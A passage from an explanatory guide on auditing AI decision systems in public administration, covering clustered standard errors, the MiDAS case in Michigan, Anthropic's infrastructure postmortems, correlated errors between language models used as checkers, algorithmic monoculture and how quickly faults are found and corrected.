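The agency doesn't have to know ρ in advance to correct for batches. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to tests of language models. A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, and the ordinary one treats every claim as a separate draw. Miller's correction adds a term for claims in the same batch. Written for errors, with x equal to 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, it becomes:

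clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1 ÷ n²) × sum of (xᵢ − p)(xⱼ − p)

The sum covers every pair of claims in the same batch, counted in both orders, and its square root is the clustered standard error. At a 3% error rate, a pair of wrong decisions adds 0.94 to the sum, a pair with one wrong decision subtracts 0.03, and a pair of right decisions adds almost nothing, so the sum grows quickly when errors fall in the same batch.

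Suppose the agency's 12 errors all come from five of the 40 offices, with four, three, three, one and one errors respectively. The ordinary standard error is 0.85 percentage points, while the clustered standard error is 1.42 points, a design effect of about 2.8.

Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models on three public tests.

| Test | What the questions in a cluster share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
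|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The effective sample size shrinks with the square of the ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions were equivalent to only about 1,030 independent ones. On RACE-H the correction hardly mattered. Both tests group questions by passage, so an operator can't infer the size of the correction from the type of cluster alone and has to calculate it. This is now easy because the software library *evalci* (2026) includes Miller's formulas.

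In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that even clustered standard errors gave intervals that missed the true rate too often. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This is the same beta-binomial model as before, with test groups in place of months.

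Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing test problems from few clusters. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.24 points, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, an approach similar to clustered standard errors, raised that coverage to 85%.

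On a programming test where all 40 tasks came from one software project, none of the intervals produced by the same approach contained the true score, because a sample from one cluster gives no information about differences between clusters. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the interval accordingly. This brought coverage back to 93–98% for a model's average success per attempt, but it worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

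The benefits agency can avoid this problem by choosing claims individually. If it has to fetch files in batches, it should take many small batches and keep an estimate of ρ from earlier audits.

### A forecast for next month

A random sample of 400 claims can estimate last month's error rate to within a couple of percentage points and still be a poor guide to next month's. If the correlation ρ between errors on any two claims in the same month is 0.01, the design effect for the system's long-run error rate is about 5, so the 400 claims provide only as much information about that rate as 80 independent claims would. A perfect review of all 100,000 claims would give the agency the month's exact error rate, but it would tell the agency only as much about the long-run rate as about 100 independent claims, because it covers a single month.

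To forecast, the agency needs the variance between months, which it can estimate from a series of audits. Suppose it has audited 400 random claims every month and found 12 errors on average. If every month had the same true error rate, the count would vary only by chance, and its variance would be 400 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 11.6. If the observed variance is 58, it is 5 times as large. Subtracting 1 from that ratio and dividing by 399 gives a correlation between errors in the same month of about ρ = 0.01.

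The ratio depends on the number of claims behind each monthly count. For the same system, it would be about 5 in audits of 400 claims but about 1,000 in a complete count of 100,000. The agency therefore has to report the sample size with the ratio, or an overseer could mistake the effect of a larger audit for a less stable system.

Pan and colleagues calculated a similar ratio for four companies' tests of driverless cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They counted how often each company's cars left autonomous mode and, after allowing for mileage and a steady trend, compared the monthly variation with the variation expected if these events were independent. The ratio was 1.09 for Cruise, 1.12 for Zoox, 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

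Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points if events were independent. Adjusting for the extra variation raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. Cruise and Pony AI still showed clear progress after the adjustment. Pan and colleagues note that the adjustment doesn't explain the extra variation, which could come from a change in routes or in the fleet.

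### Figures to report

These calculations measure how much errors cluster but not why, so the agency should also group its errors by cause. For example, it might find that all 3,000 errors in a month occurred because the system misread the income box on a new claim form.

| Figure | Invented month |
|---|---|
| Errors grouped by cause | New form 1,200; late wage data 500; unclear rule on shared households 400; no shared cause found 900 |
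| Share due to the largest cause | 40% |
| Most cases hit by one shared fault | 6,000 claims exposed, of which 1,200 went wrong because of it |
| Error rate in the worst cluster | 21.7% on the new form, against 1.8% on all others |
| Observed variance over binomial variance | 5, in monthly audits of 400 claims |
| Bad-month forecast | 6,240 errors, exceeded in one month in twenty (beta-binomial) |

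An inspectorate would respond differently to this month than to one with 3,000 unrelated errors. It could have the agency withdraw the form, reopen 6,000 decisions and leave the other 94,000 alone.

The agency starts by auditing a random sample of cases. If five of the 12 errors it finds involve the new form, the form's share of all errors could be anywhere from about 19% to 68%. But once reviewers have spotted the form, staff can use the case log to list all 6,000 claims made on it and review a random sample of them. If 200 reviews find 43 errors, the error rate on the form is between 16% and 28%.

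When an error has more than one possible cause, the agency can correct one at a time, such as the income figure, and rerun the claim on a copy of the system. If the decision is then right, the income figure was at fault. An error that needs two corrections belongs under both causes, and the agency should report how many such errors there are, because they make the counts by cause add up to more than the total number of errors.

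A high ρ doesn't by itself prove that a shared fault exists. Qiu showed this on a set of maths problems by treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a cluster. The formula predicted that drawing whole clusters would make the score 3.14 times as variable, close to the measured 2.87. The extra variability disappeared when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty fixed, so it wasn't evidence of a shared fault. Similarly, errors may cluster by office simply because some offices receive harder claims. The agency should compare claims of similar difficulty before it blames an office or its software.

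The worst-cluster figure also needs a second sample because the office with the highest error rate in the audit may just have been unlucky. Suppose the agency audits 400 claims, eight from each of 50 offices, and every office has a true error rate of 3%. There is still about a two-in-three chance that at least one office will have two or more errors in its eight claims, an apparent rate of at least 25%. Auditing new claims from that office would show whether its true error rate is high.

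### MiDAS in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided unemployment-fraud cases in Michigan without human backup, according to Government Technology. Some of the cases dated back to 2007. The usually quoted error rate of 93% comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts behind that rate. The final review covered every case in which the claimant had not appealed, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

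| Review | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial review, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Final review, computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Final review, computer and then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Final review, all cases | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

The 93% figure is correct for the cases in the partial review but too high for the system as a whole. If those 22,427 cases are among the 40,195 that the computer decided alone, the state reversed only about 74% of the rest. The first cases reviewed were evidently not typical, a problem that a random sample would have avoided.

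The state reviewed only people it had accused of fraud, so these percentages measure the precision of its fraud findings (about 30% in the final review). They do not measure the error rate across all unemployment claims or how much fraud the system missed.

The number of people affected is less certain. An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives a figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused. The state counted 49,910 people across all cases from the period, including those it upheld, and some people had more than one case. If people whose cases were reversed had the average number of cases, the 44,100 reversals would correspond to roughly 32,500 people. The 40,000 figure could still be right if most reversals involved people with a single case.

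The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. According to the state, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A report that counted only incorrect findings of overpayment, and not incorrect findings of fraud, would show a much lower error rate for the same decisions.

MiDAS is also an example of errors with one dominant cause. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) broke down 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, or about 4,950, the state had spread a person's wages evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. The US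 Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

Staff were involved to some degree in all 6,872 of those cases, so adding people to the process had not removed the shared fault. An investigator who accepts averaged wages as evidence will repeat the computer's mistake. The breakdown doesn't cover the cases the computer decided alone, so we can't assume the same 72% applies to them.

The state announced $20.8 million in refunds in 2017, and the Ford School describes a later $20 million settlement. An early report on errors by cause would have shown the state that dropping one rule could prevent thousands of false accusations.

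### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is both provider and operator when people use them through its own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. A routine change to how traffic was distributed raised that share on 29 August, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration introduced on 25 August made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or write obvious errors in code. A software change released the same day triggered a fault in the compiler, which translates code for the chips, so models sometimes failed to consider the most probable next word.

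About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the routing error had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This is consistent with 0.8% of requests being misrouted. If each request had independently faced that chance, someone who sent 44 requests would have had about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. At the worst hour's rate, two requests would have given about the same chance.

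Errors within a user's session were correlated because routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. For the same number of misrouted requests, sticky routing affects fewer users but misroutes more of each affected user's requests. An overseer therefore needs both the share of requests and the share of users affected, preferably with the number of users affected repeatedly.

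Customers' exposure also depended on where they got the model. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. These figures cover different periods from the 16%, so the comparison is inexact, but the differences are large enough that a global average would have been a poor guide to most customers' exposure.

Anthropic published far more than the law required, but an overseer still couldn't complete the table above from its account. The account gives shares of requests but not the total number. It also measures misrouted requests rather than bad answers, and some misrouted requests probably got good answers.

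### When recent months have been quiet

Any forecast from past months can be seriously wrong if no shared fault has occurred yet. The variance between months will be small, the estimate of ρ will be close to zero, and the forecast will look excellent until a shared fault occurs.

The arithmetic supports the objection. In the rare-fault model, where one month in fifty is bad, the agency has about a 62% chance of seeing no bad months in two years. By the 3/n rule for rare errors, 24 months without a fault show only that the monthly chance of one is below about 12%. Ordinary variation is also hard to measure. If 12 monthly audits of 400 claims give a variance ratio of 5, the plausible range for ρ runs from about 0.004 to 0.034, even if the monthly counts follow a normal curve.

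The agency can learn about faults that haven't happened by causing some on purpose. It first lists every part that many claims share, such as the model version, the prompt, each data feed, each form reader and the routing rules, and uses the case log to count the claims that pass through each. Then it breaks those parts one at a time on a copy of the system and runs old claims with known answers. Engineers call this fault injection. The results might look like this:

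| Injected fault | Monthly claims exposed | Extra wrong decisions in the test | Possible extra errors in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line on savings missing from the prompt | 100,000 | 12% | 12,000 |
| Wage data one month out of date | 60,000 | 8% | 4,800 |
| Income box misread on the new form | 6,000 | 20% | 1,200 |

The agency now has an estimate of the largest shared fault on its list, even if no such fault has occurred so far. The damage also depends on how quickly staff notice the fault. If a line were missing from the prompt and staff restored it within a week, it would cause about 3,000 extra errors.

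Faults can spread between parts, so testing each part alone isn't enough. Pan and colleagues describe a study that injected errors into the systems a simulated driverless car uses to detect objects and locate itself. Models that treated each system's errors as independent fitted the data worse than one that let an error in one system trigger errors in another. The benefits agency could run a similar test by delaying the wage data and making the form reader faulty at the same time.

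Fault injection shows how large a fault could be, but not how often it will happen. Pan and colleagues make the same point about recent tests of AI agents, whose artificial faults cannot support estimates of failure rates until field records confirm them. The agency could report the 12,000 as a scenario without a probability. If it has to attach one, it could use the provider's record of faulty releases at other customers, provided those customers run the same software. (Errors that different models have in common are a separate problem, which the next section takes up.)

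Tests before each release can prevent some shared faults. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 past claims. The bad update described earlier, which raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, would raise the number of errors from about 20 to about 100, an increase the agency would easily notice. The test claims have to resemble current ones, though, because claims on the old form would not test how the system reads the new one.

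Anthropic's experience is a warning against relying on such tests. In 2025 its evaluations did not detect the worse answers users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more shared faults from March and April 2026. One was an instruction in the prompt to keep answers short, which passed several weeks of internal testing before release. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Another fault was a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after more than an hour idle. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test because it occurred only in those sessions.

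Anthropic responded to the 2026 faults by promising broad tests for every change to the Claude Code prompt and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. A gradual rollout limits the damage from faults that testing misses. If the agency gives a new version only 5% of a week's 25,000 claims, an error rate of 5% produces about 60 wrong decisions instead of 1,250. The agency then has to audit a random sample of the claims the new version handled before giving it more. In 2025 Anthropic usually released changes to small groups first, but it still missed the three bugs.

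## Errors shared by different AI systems

Pre-release tests and gradual rollouts miss some faults, so an operator may add a second AI system to check the first. Suppose the benefits agency buys a checker that reads each of the month's 100,000 claims with the system's decision and flags the decisions that look wrong. Suppose also that caseworkers decide the flagged claims afresh and get all of them right. If the checker misses 10% of errors whatever their cause, 300 of the system's 3,000 remain and the error rate falls from 3% to 0.3%. If it misses 60% of the errors this system makes, 1,800 remain and the rate falls only to 1.8%.

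Both figures could be true of one checker. Its provider may have measured the 10% on old claims that caseworkers got wrong. But in the invented month described earlier, 1,200 of the system's errors came from a misread form and 500 from late wage data. A checker that uses the same form reader and wage data would start from the same wrong income and pass all 1,700. If it also missed 10% of the other 1,300 errors, it would miss 1,830 of the 3,000, or 61%.

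The agency therefore needs the conditional miss rate, the share of the system's actual errors that a later check misses. Multiplying it by the system's error rate gives the error rate after the check. An operator that uses the provider's 10% instead assumes that the two systems fail independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two US universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than independent failures would produce.

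### Estimating the conditional miss rate

The agency can't calculate the conditional miss rate from the checker's log, because nobody has checked the passed claims for errors. It can estimate the rate by having people review a random sample of those claims. Suppose the checker flags the decisions on 3,200 claims and passes the other 96,800. Caseworkers find that 1,200 of the flagged decisions were wrong. Reviewers who don't know what either system concluded then examine 800 of the passed claims and find 15 errors. This implies about 1,800 errors among all the passed claims, so the checker missed about 1,800 of 3,000 errors, or 60%. Because the sample contains only 15 errors, the 95% interval is wide, from about 48% to 71%.

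Reviewers' mistakes can change the estimate substantially. If they recognised only ten of the 15 errors, it would drop to 50%. If they instead wrongly rejected 1% of the correct decisions, they would count about eight of those as errors, and the estimate would rise to 70%.

Staff can measure the checker's miss rate with less work by planting errors. They take 300 claims whose right answers they know, attach a wrong decision to each, and run the checker on them in a copy of the system so that no claimant receives one. If the checker passes 30, its miss rate is 10%, with an interval of about 7% to 14%. The narrow interval is misleading because staff plant the errors that people think of, such as refusing someone whose income is plainly below the limit, and the system's own errors may be very different.

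The agency's random audit is a better source of test errors. It finds about 12 real errors a month, or 144 a year. If the checker misses 84 of those, its miss rate is 58%, with an interval of about 50% to 66%. The collection becomes outdated when either system changes. It should exclude errors found through complaints or by the checker itself, because those are errors that a person or system was able to notice.

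### Measures of similarity between models

An operator choosing a checker would like to know beforehand whether it tends to fail where the system fails. Researchers study this by giving two models the same questions. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Only model A right | 10 |
| Only model B right | 10 |
| Both wrong, same wrong option | 8 |
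| Both wrong, different wrong options | 2 |

Each model is right on 80 questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four questions instead of ten.

The simplest measure is how often the two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which here is 8 times out of 10. Models that picked among the three wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. This measure is useless for systems that only approve or refuse claims, because two systems that are both wrong about a claim must have given the same answer.

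In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) proposed a chance-adjusted measure of similarity, κp. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa for human reviewers, but chance agreement depends on how accurate the models are. For example, if two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to 78, their observed agreement is 0.78. By chance, both would be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8, and both would pick the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, for a total of 0.653. κp is then (0.78 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.37. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. When a model gives a probability for each option, κp uses those probabilities, so a near tie counts as partial agreement.

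κp also works for approvals and refusals. Suppose the agency's checker decides every claim itself and, like the system, gets 3% wrong, and that both are wrong on 1.8% of claims. They agree on 97.6% of claims, while independent systems would agree on 94.2%, so κp is 0.59. For two yes-or-no systems with the same error rate p, κp equals the ordinary correlation ρ between their errors, and this gives a useful conversion:

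conditional miss rate = p + ρ(1 − p)

If p is 3%, a correlation of 0.59 produces a miss rate of 60%. Even a correlation of 0.2 produces a miss rate of 22%, about seven times the 3% expected if the errors were independent.

When a system produces numbers, such as a forecast or an estimate of someone's income, each error is the estimate minus the true value. Researchers calculate the correlation between two systems' errors across cases.

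### What tests of language models found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions from the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models tested on 12,032 questions from the second, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Such agreement was more common between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between accurate models, even when they shared neither.

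Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models tend to be more similar to each other. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity (κp) to models from other developers in its band. In a separate test, nine AI judges marked other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A checker from a different company could therefore still be lenient towards the agency's system.

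The models in both studies date mostly from 2024 or earlier. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested two models from the same period, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with Claude Sonnet, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error on a question was the probability it gave for yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

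A correlation of 0.77 between forecasts is less alarming than it would be between decisions, because the events being forecast cause part of it. If two forecasters both give a 30% chance to each of ten events and three of them happen, their errors are identical even though neither made a mistake. Spiro compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in forecasting crowds. Unexpected events affect people's errors too, so the gap suggests that the models' errors also have other causes in common. But the human range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

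*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for AI judges. The models had to choose the better answer in each pair. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). By the conversion above, when one model was wrong, each of the others was also wrong about 60% of the time. By the design-effect formula used for batches of claims, the three judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

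Weaker models shared far fewer of these errors. The five open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues also tested, which anyone can download, were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. On these averages, an open-weight checker would miss roughly 45% of a leading model's errors instead of 60%, but it would also wrongly flag about a third of the correct answers instead of 3% or 4%. If the same held for benefit claims, the agency's caseworkers would have to redo more than 30,000 decisions a month.

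When Hossain and colleagues added the five open-weight models to six leading ones, the panel's effective size rose from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok on their own. An operator that picks checkers only for their independence could end up with a less accurate check.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to compare models without labelled cases. They collected about 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, some of them from 2026, and measured how much one model's text helps compression software shorten another's. Some of this effect depends on which characters the models use, so they repeated the measurement on scrambled text and removed the part it explained. They treat the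 remainder as a sign of how differently two models generate text.

Next, they gave the models ten benchmarks and counted the wrong answers that each pair shared, corrected for chance. Pairs that differed more in how they generated text shared fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The chance-corrected score for shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. This relationship is too weak to establish that any particular pair fails independently. The agency could use the method to narrow its list of candidate checkers, but it would still have to measure the conditional miss rate of the one it buys.

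### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Some agreement between models may come from the test rather than the models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined GPT and Claude models on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On one question, all four models answered D, but the answer key listed B. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern shared across 24 models, apart from overall skill, was an artefact of multiple-choice tests, a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mainly on one small model.

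Wrong answer keys inflate the correlation between models' errors most when the models are accurate. Suppose 4% of the questions in a test have wrong keys, and two models answer all of those questions correctly but are marked wrong. Each model also makes real errors on another 4% of questions, independently. Both score 92%, and their measured errors have a correlation of about 0.48, even though they share no weaknesses. This correlation is within the interval that Hossain and colleagues report for GPT, Claude and Grok.

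Hossain and colleagues tested for such effects. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels raised the mean correlation among their main group of judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were open-weight models that were already often wrong, so a few bad labels could make little difference. Hossain and colleagues also found that adjusting for the difficulty of each question left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on RewardBench. However, they measured difficulty by how well the open-weight models did, and models that miss a third of the questions can't reliably show which answer keys are wrong. The 0.56 may therefore be too high. Experts could check this by reviewing the questions that all three models got wrong.

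The agency can do the same with its own claims. If the system and the checker both disagree with the reference judgement, a senior caseworker can decide the claim again without seeing any of the three answers. If the reference judgement was wrong, the agency should correct it and recalculate the error rate and the conditional miss rate.

Two systems may both get a claim wrong because it is hard, but the decision is still wrong. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of their result. Where difficulty does explain shared errors, buying a checking system from another company won't help much, and the agency should send those claims to caseworkers.

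### The same person refused everywhere

Systems that don't check each other can also share errors, because many operators use the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied this situation, which they call algorithmic monoculture, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They warn that if all employers or lenders use one algorithm, some applicants may be unable to get a job or loan anywhere.

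Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. They measure it with a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every operator fails ÷ product of the operators' failure rates

The baseline is the share one would expect if the operators failed people independently. Suppose three agencies handle housing, disability and unemployment benefits. The same 95,000 entitled people apply to all three, and each agency wrongly refuses 1,000 of them.

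| | Independent errors | Same people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals at each agency | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals in total | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| People wrongly refused at least once | about 2,970 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly refused by all three | almost certainly none | 1,000 |

Each agency would correctly report that it wrongly refused 1.05% of entitled claimants. Only the last two rows differ, and no agency can calculate them from its own records. The homogenisation ratio is 1 if errors are independent and about 9,000 if the agencies refuse the same people. Ratios become very large when failure rates are low, so an overseer should also publish the number of people affected.

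Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components causes models to fail the same people. On credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records from the same source, although the two groups had almost identical error rates. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects. In one image test, models built on a shared pre-trained model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch. An overseer therefore can't infer the harm from a list of suppliers alone and has to look at outcomes.

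*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looked for systemic failures, meaning inputs that every competing service gets wrong. It used test results from 2020 to 2022 for commercial services that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text, with three services for each task. On one set of spoken digits, the three services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have got the same recording wrong about 2.7% of the time, but they did so 12.9% of the time. In all 11 datasets, the three services failed together more often than independent errors would predict.

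Improvements to individual services did little for the people whom every service failed. When a service improved, on average only 10% of the improvement came on items that both competitors got wrong, although these made up 27% of the items it could have improved on. In one case, Amazon's service corrected its errors on 78 items that both competitors also got wrong but started to fail on another 78, so the number of items that all three got wrong didn't change.

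These services are much older than current language models. People also share errors. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists were both right or both wrong more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The same was true of two AI models, but by a smaller margin. The models' shared failures were concentrated on the darkest skin, where they exceeded the independent rate by about eight percentage points, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

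Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models that rank job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% received none. If every firm used the same model, they would all pick the same quarter and leave out 75%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so these percentages aren't error rates.

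The simulation also supports an argument for shared models. When Kim and colleagues gave each firm one job to fill, applicants got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured could choose among several offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage that people who could apply to 30 firms had over those who could apply to only one. Neither benefit applies to the three agencies, where refusing one entitled claimant doesn't free a place for another.

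### Bad months that coincide

Sharing a model also increases the number of errors nationwide in the worst months. Suppose 20 agencies each have the rare-fault pattern from the previous section, with about 2,760 errors in an ordinary month and 14,900 in one month out of fifty. If their faults are unrelated, at most two agencies have a bad month in more than 99% of months, and the total stays below about 80,000 errors. If all 20 use the same model and the fault lies in the model, they all have their bad month together and make 298,000 errors in one month out of fifty.

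Each agency's own history looks the same whether or not its bad months coincide with those of other agencies. An inspectorate could therefore read and approve 20 agencies' separate reports without learning that the appeals system might face a bad month from all 20 at once.

### What the overseer has to collect

Toups and colleagues point out that decision-makers usually cannot see one another's decisions, and that no single one is responsible for the failures they share. The overseer therefore has to gather evidence of these failures, and error rates alone are not enough.

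| Information from each operator | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model and version, with the date of each change | Find every operator that a faulty release reached |
| Supplier of each important part, such as the form reader or wage data | Find common parts inside products with different names |
| Result for each claim in a common test set | See whether different systems fail on the same claims |
| Linked outcomes, where privacy law allows | Count the people whom every operator wrongly refused |

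Brand names don't reliably show what AI systems have in common. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from another company, Writer, chose the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Bommasani and colleagues write that outsiders can rarely identify shared components, but that a high rate of shared failure could justify giving auditors access to the systems. An overseer could therefore use test results to decide which suppliers to question.

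The inspectorate could run a common test by sending all three agencies the same 1,000 invented claims, adapted to each agency's rules and with known right answers. Suppose each system gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3%, but the results for individual claims show that all three failed on the same 18. If their errors were independent, the chance of even one shared failure in the whole test would be about 3%. The inspectorate would have to keep the claims secret and replace them regularly, or providers could tune their systems to the test.

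The inspectorate can't use invented claims to find out how many real people all three agencies refused. To count them, it has to match claimants' records across agencies, which privacy law may forbid. Bommasani and colleagues suggest comparing failure rates by group instead, but this comparison can miss most of the problem. In their census data, homogenisation was close to 1 for racial groups and higher for individuals.

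Few existing rules require any of this. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that analyses of several firms sharing one algorithm remain rare. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has since January 2025 required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors can use these registers to find a supplier on which many firms depend. But the registers cover technology services in general, so they don't have to show which version of a model decided a case.

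### Correcting a shared model once

One clear advantage of a shared model is that its provider can correct a fault for everyone. If 20 agencies use the same form reader and one discovers that the software misreads the income box, a single repair protects claimants at all 20. With 20 different products, each agency would have to find and fix its own faults.

Agencies that share a model can also pool their audits. If an agency checks 400 random claims and finds no case of a particular error, the 3/n rule puts the error's rate below 0.75%. Twenty agencies with the same result on the same version would have 8,000 claims between them, which lowers the limit for their average rate to about 0.04%. Pooling works less well if the agencies' claims differ, because an error confined to one agency's claimants could barely raise the average.

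Neither advantage comes automatically. The agency that finds the fault has to tell the provider, and the provider has to tell the other 19. The repair changes only future decisions, so each agency also has to reopen the claims it has already refused. The repair is itself a new release, so it needs a gradual rollout too, and claimants at the last agencies to receive it are exposed to the old fault for longer.

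## How quickly errors are found, reported and corrected

An AI system might let the benefits agency in the invented example decide a case in two minutes instead of nine days. A claimant whom the system wrongly refuses may still wait months for the money, because someone has to find the error, report it, correct it and stop it recurring. Operators that call a system fast usually mean the time it takes to decide a case, which excludes that wait.

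### Five dates for each fault

Suppose a software update makes the system wrongly refuse 1% of claims, on top of its usual errors.

| Date | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The update goes live | |
| 9 March | A reviewer recognises the fault | Fault to detection: 8 days |
| 12 March | The agency tells the inspectorate | Detection to notice: 3 days |
| 13 March | Staff restore the old version | Notice to containment: 1 day |
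| 30 April | The agency pays everyone it wrongly refused | Containment to correction: 48 days |

The fault harms about 33 people a day, or about 400 by 13 March. On average, they go without money for six days before the fault is contained and 48 days after. Slow correction therefore causes almost 90% of the days without money, but an agency that reported only its time to containment could claim to have dealt with the fault in 12 days.

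Some operators will switch off a faulty update before informing the overseer, which reverses two of the steps. The agency should therefore report the five dates and let readers calculate the intervals. Staff have to reconstruct the first date from the case log because nobody knows on 1 March that anything is wrong.

### Medians and open cases

Suppose instead that the agency works through the 400 refusals one at a time. By 30 April it has corrected 240 of them: 120 within 20 days of containment, another 80 within 35 days and the last 40 within 48 days. The median for the corrected cases is 20 days. But 160 people are still waiting, and if the agency counts all 400, the median is 35 days. The 90th percentile, the time within which the agency corrects nine cases in ten, is not yet known but is more than 48 days.

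An agency that excludes open cases from its median correction time can lower that median by leaving hard cases open. A median over all cases can also mislead, because an agency that corrects 51% of cases in a day and the rest in a year has a median of one day. A high percentile, such as the 90th, would show the year-long delays.

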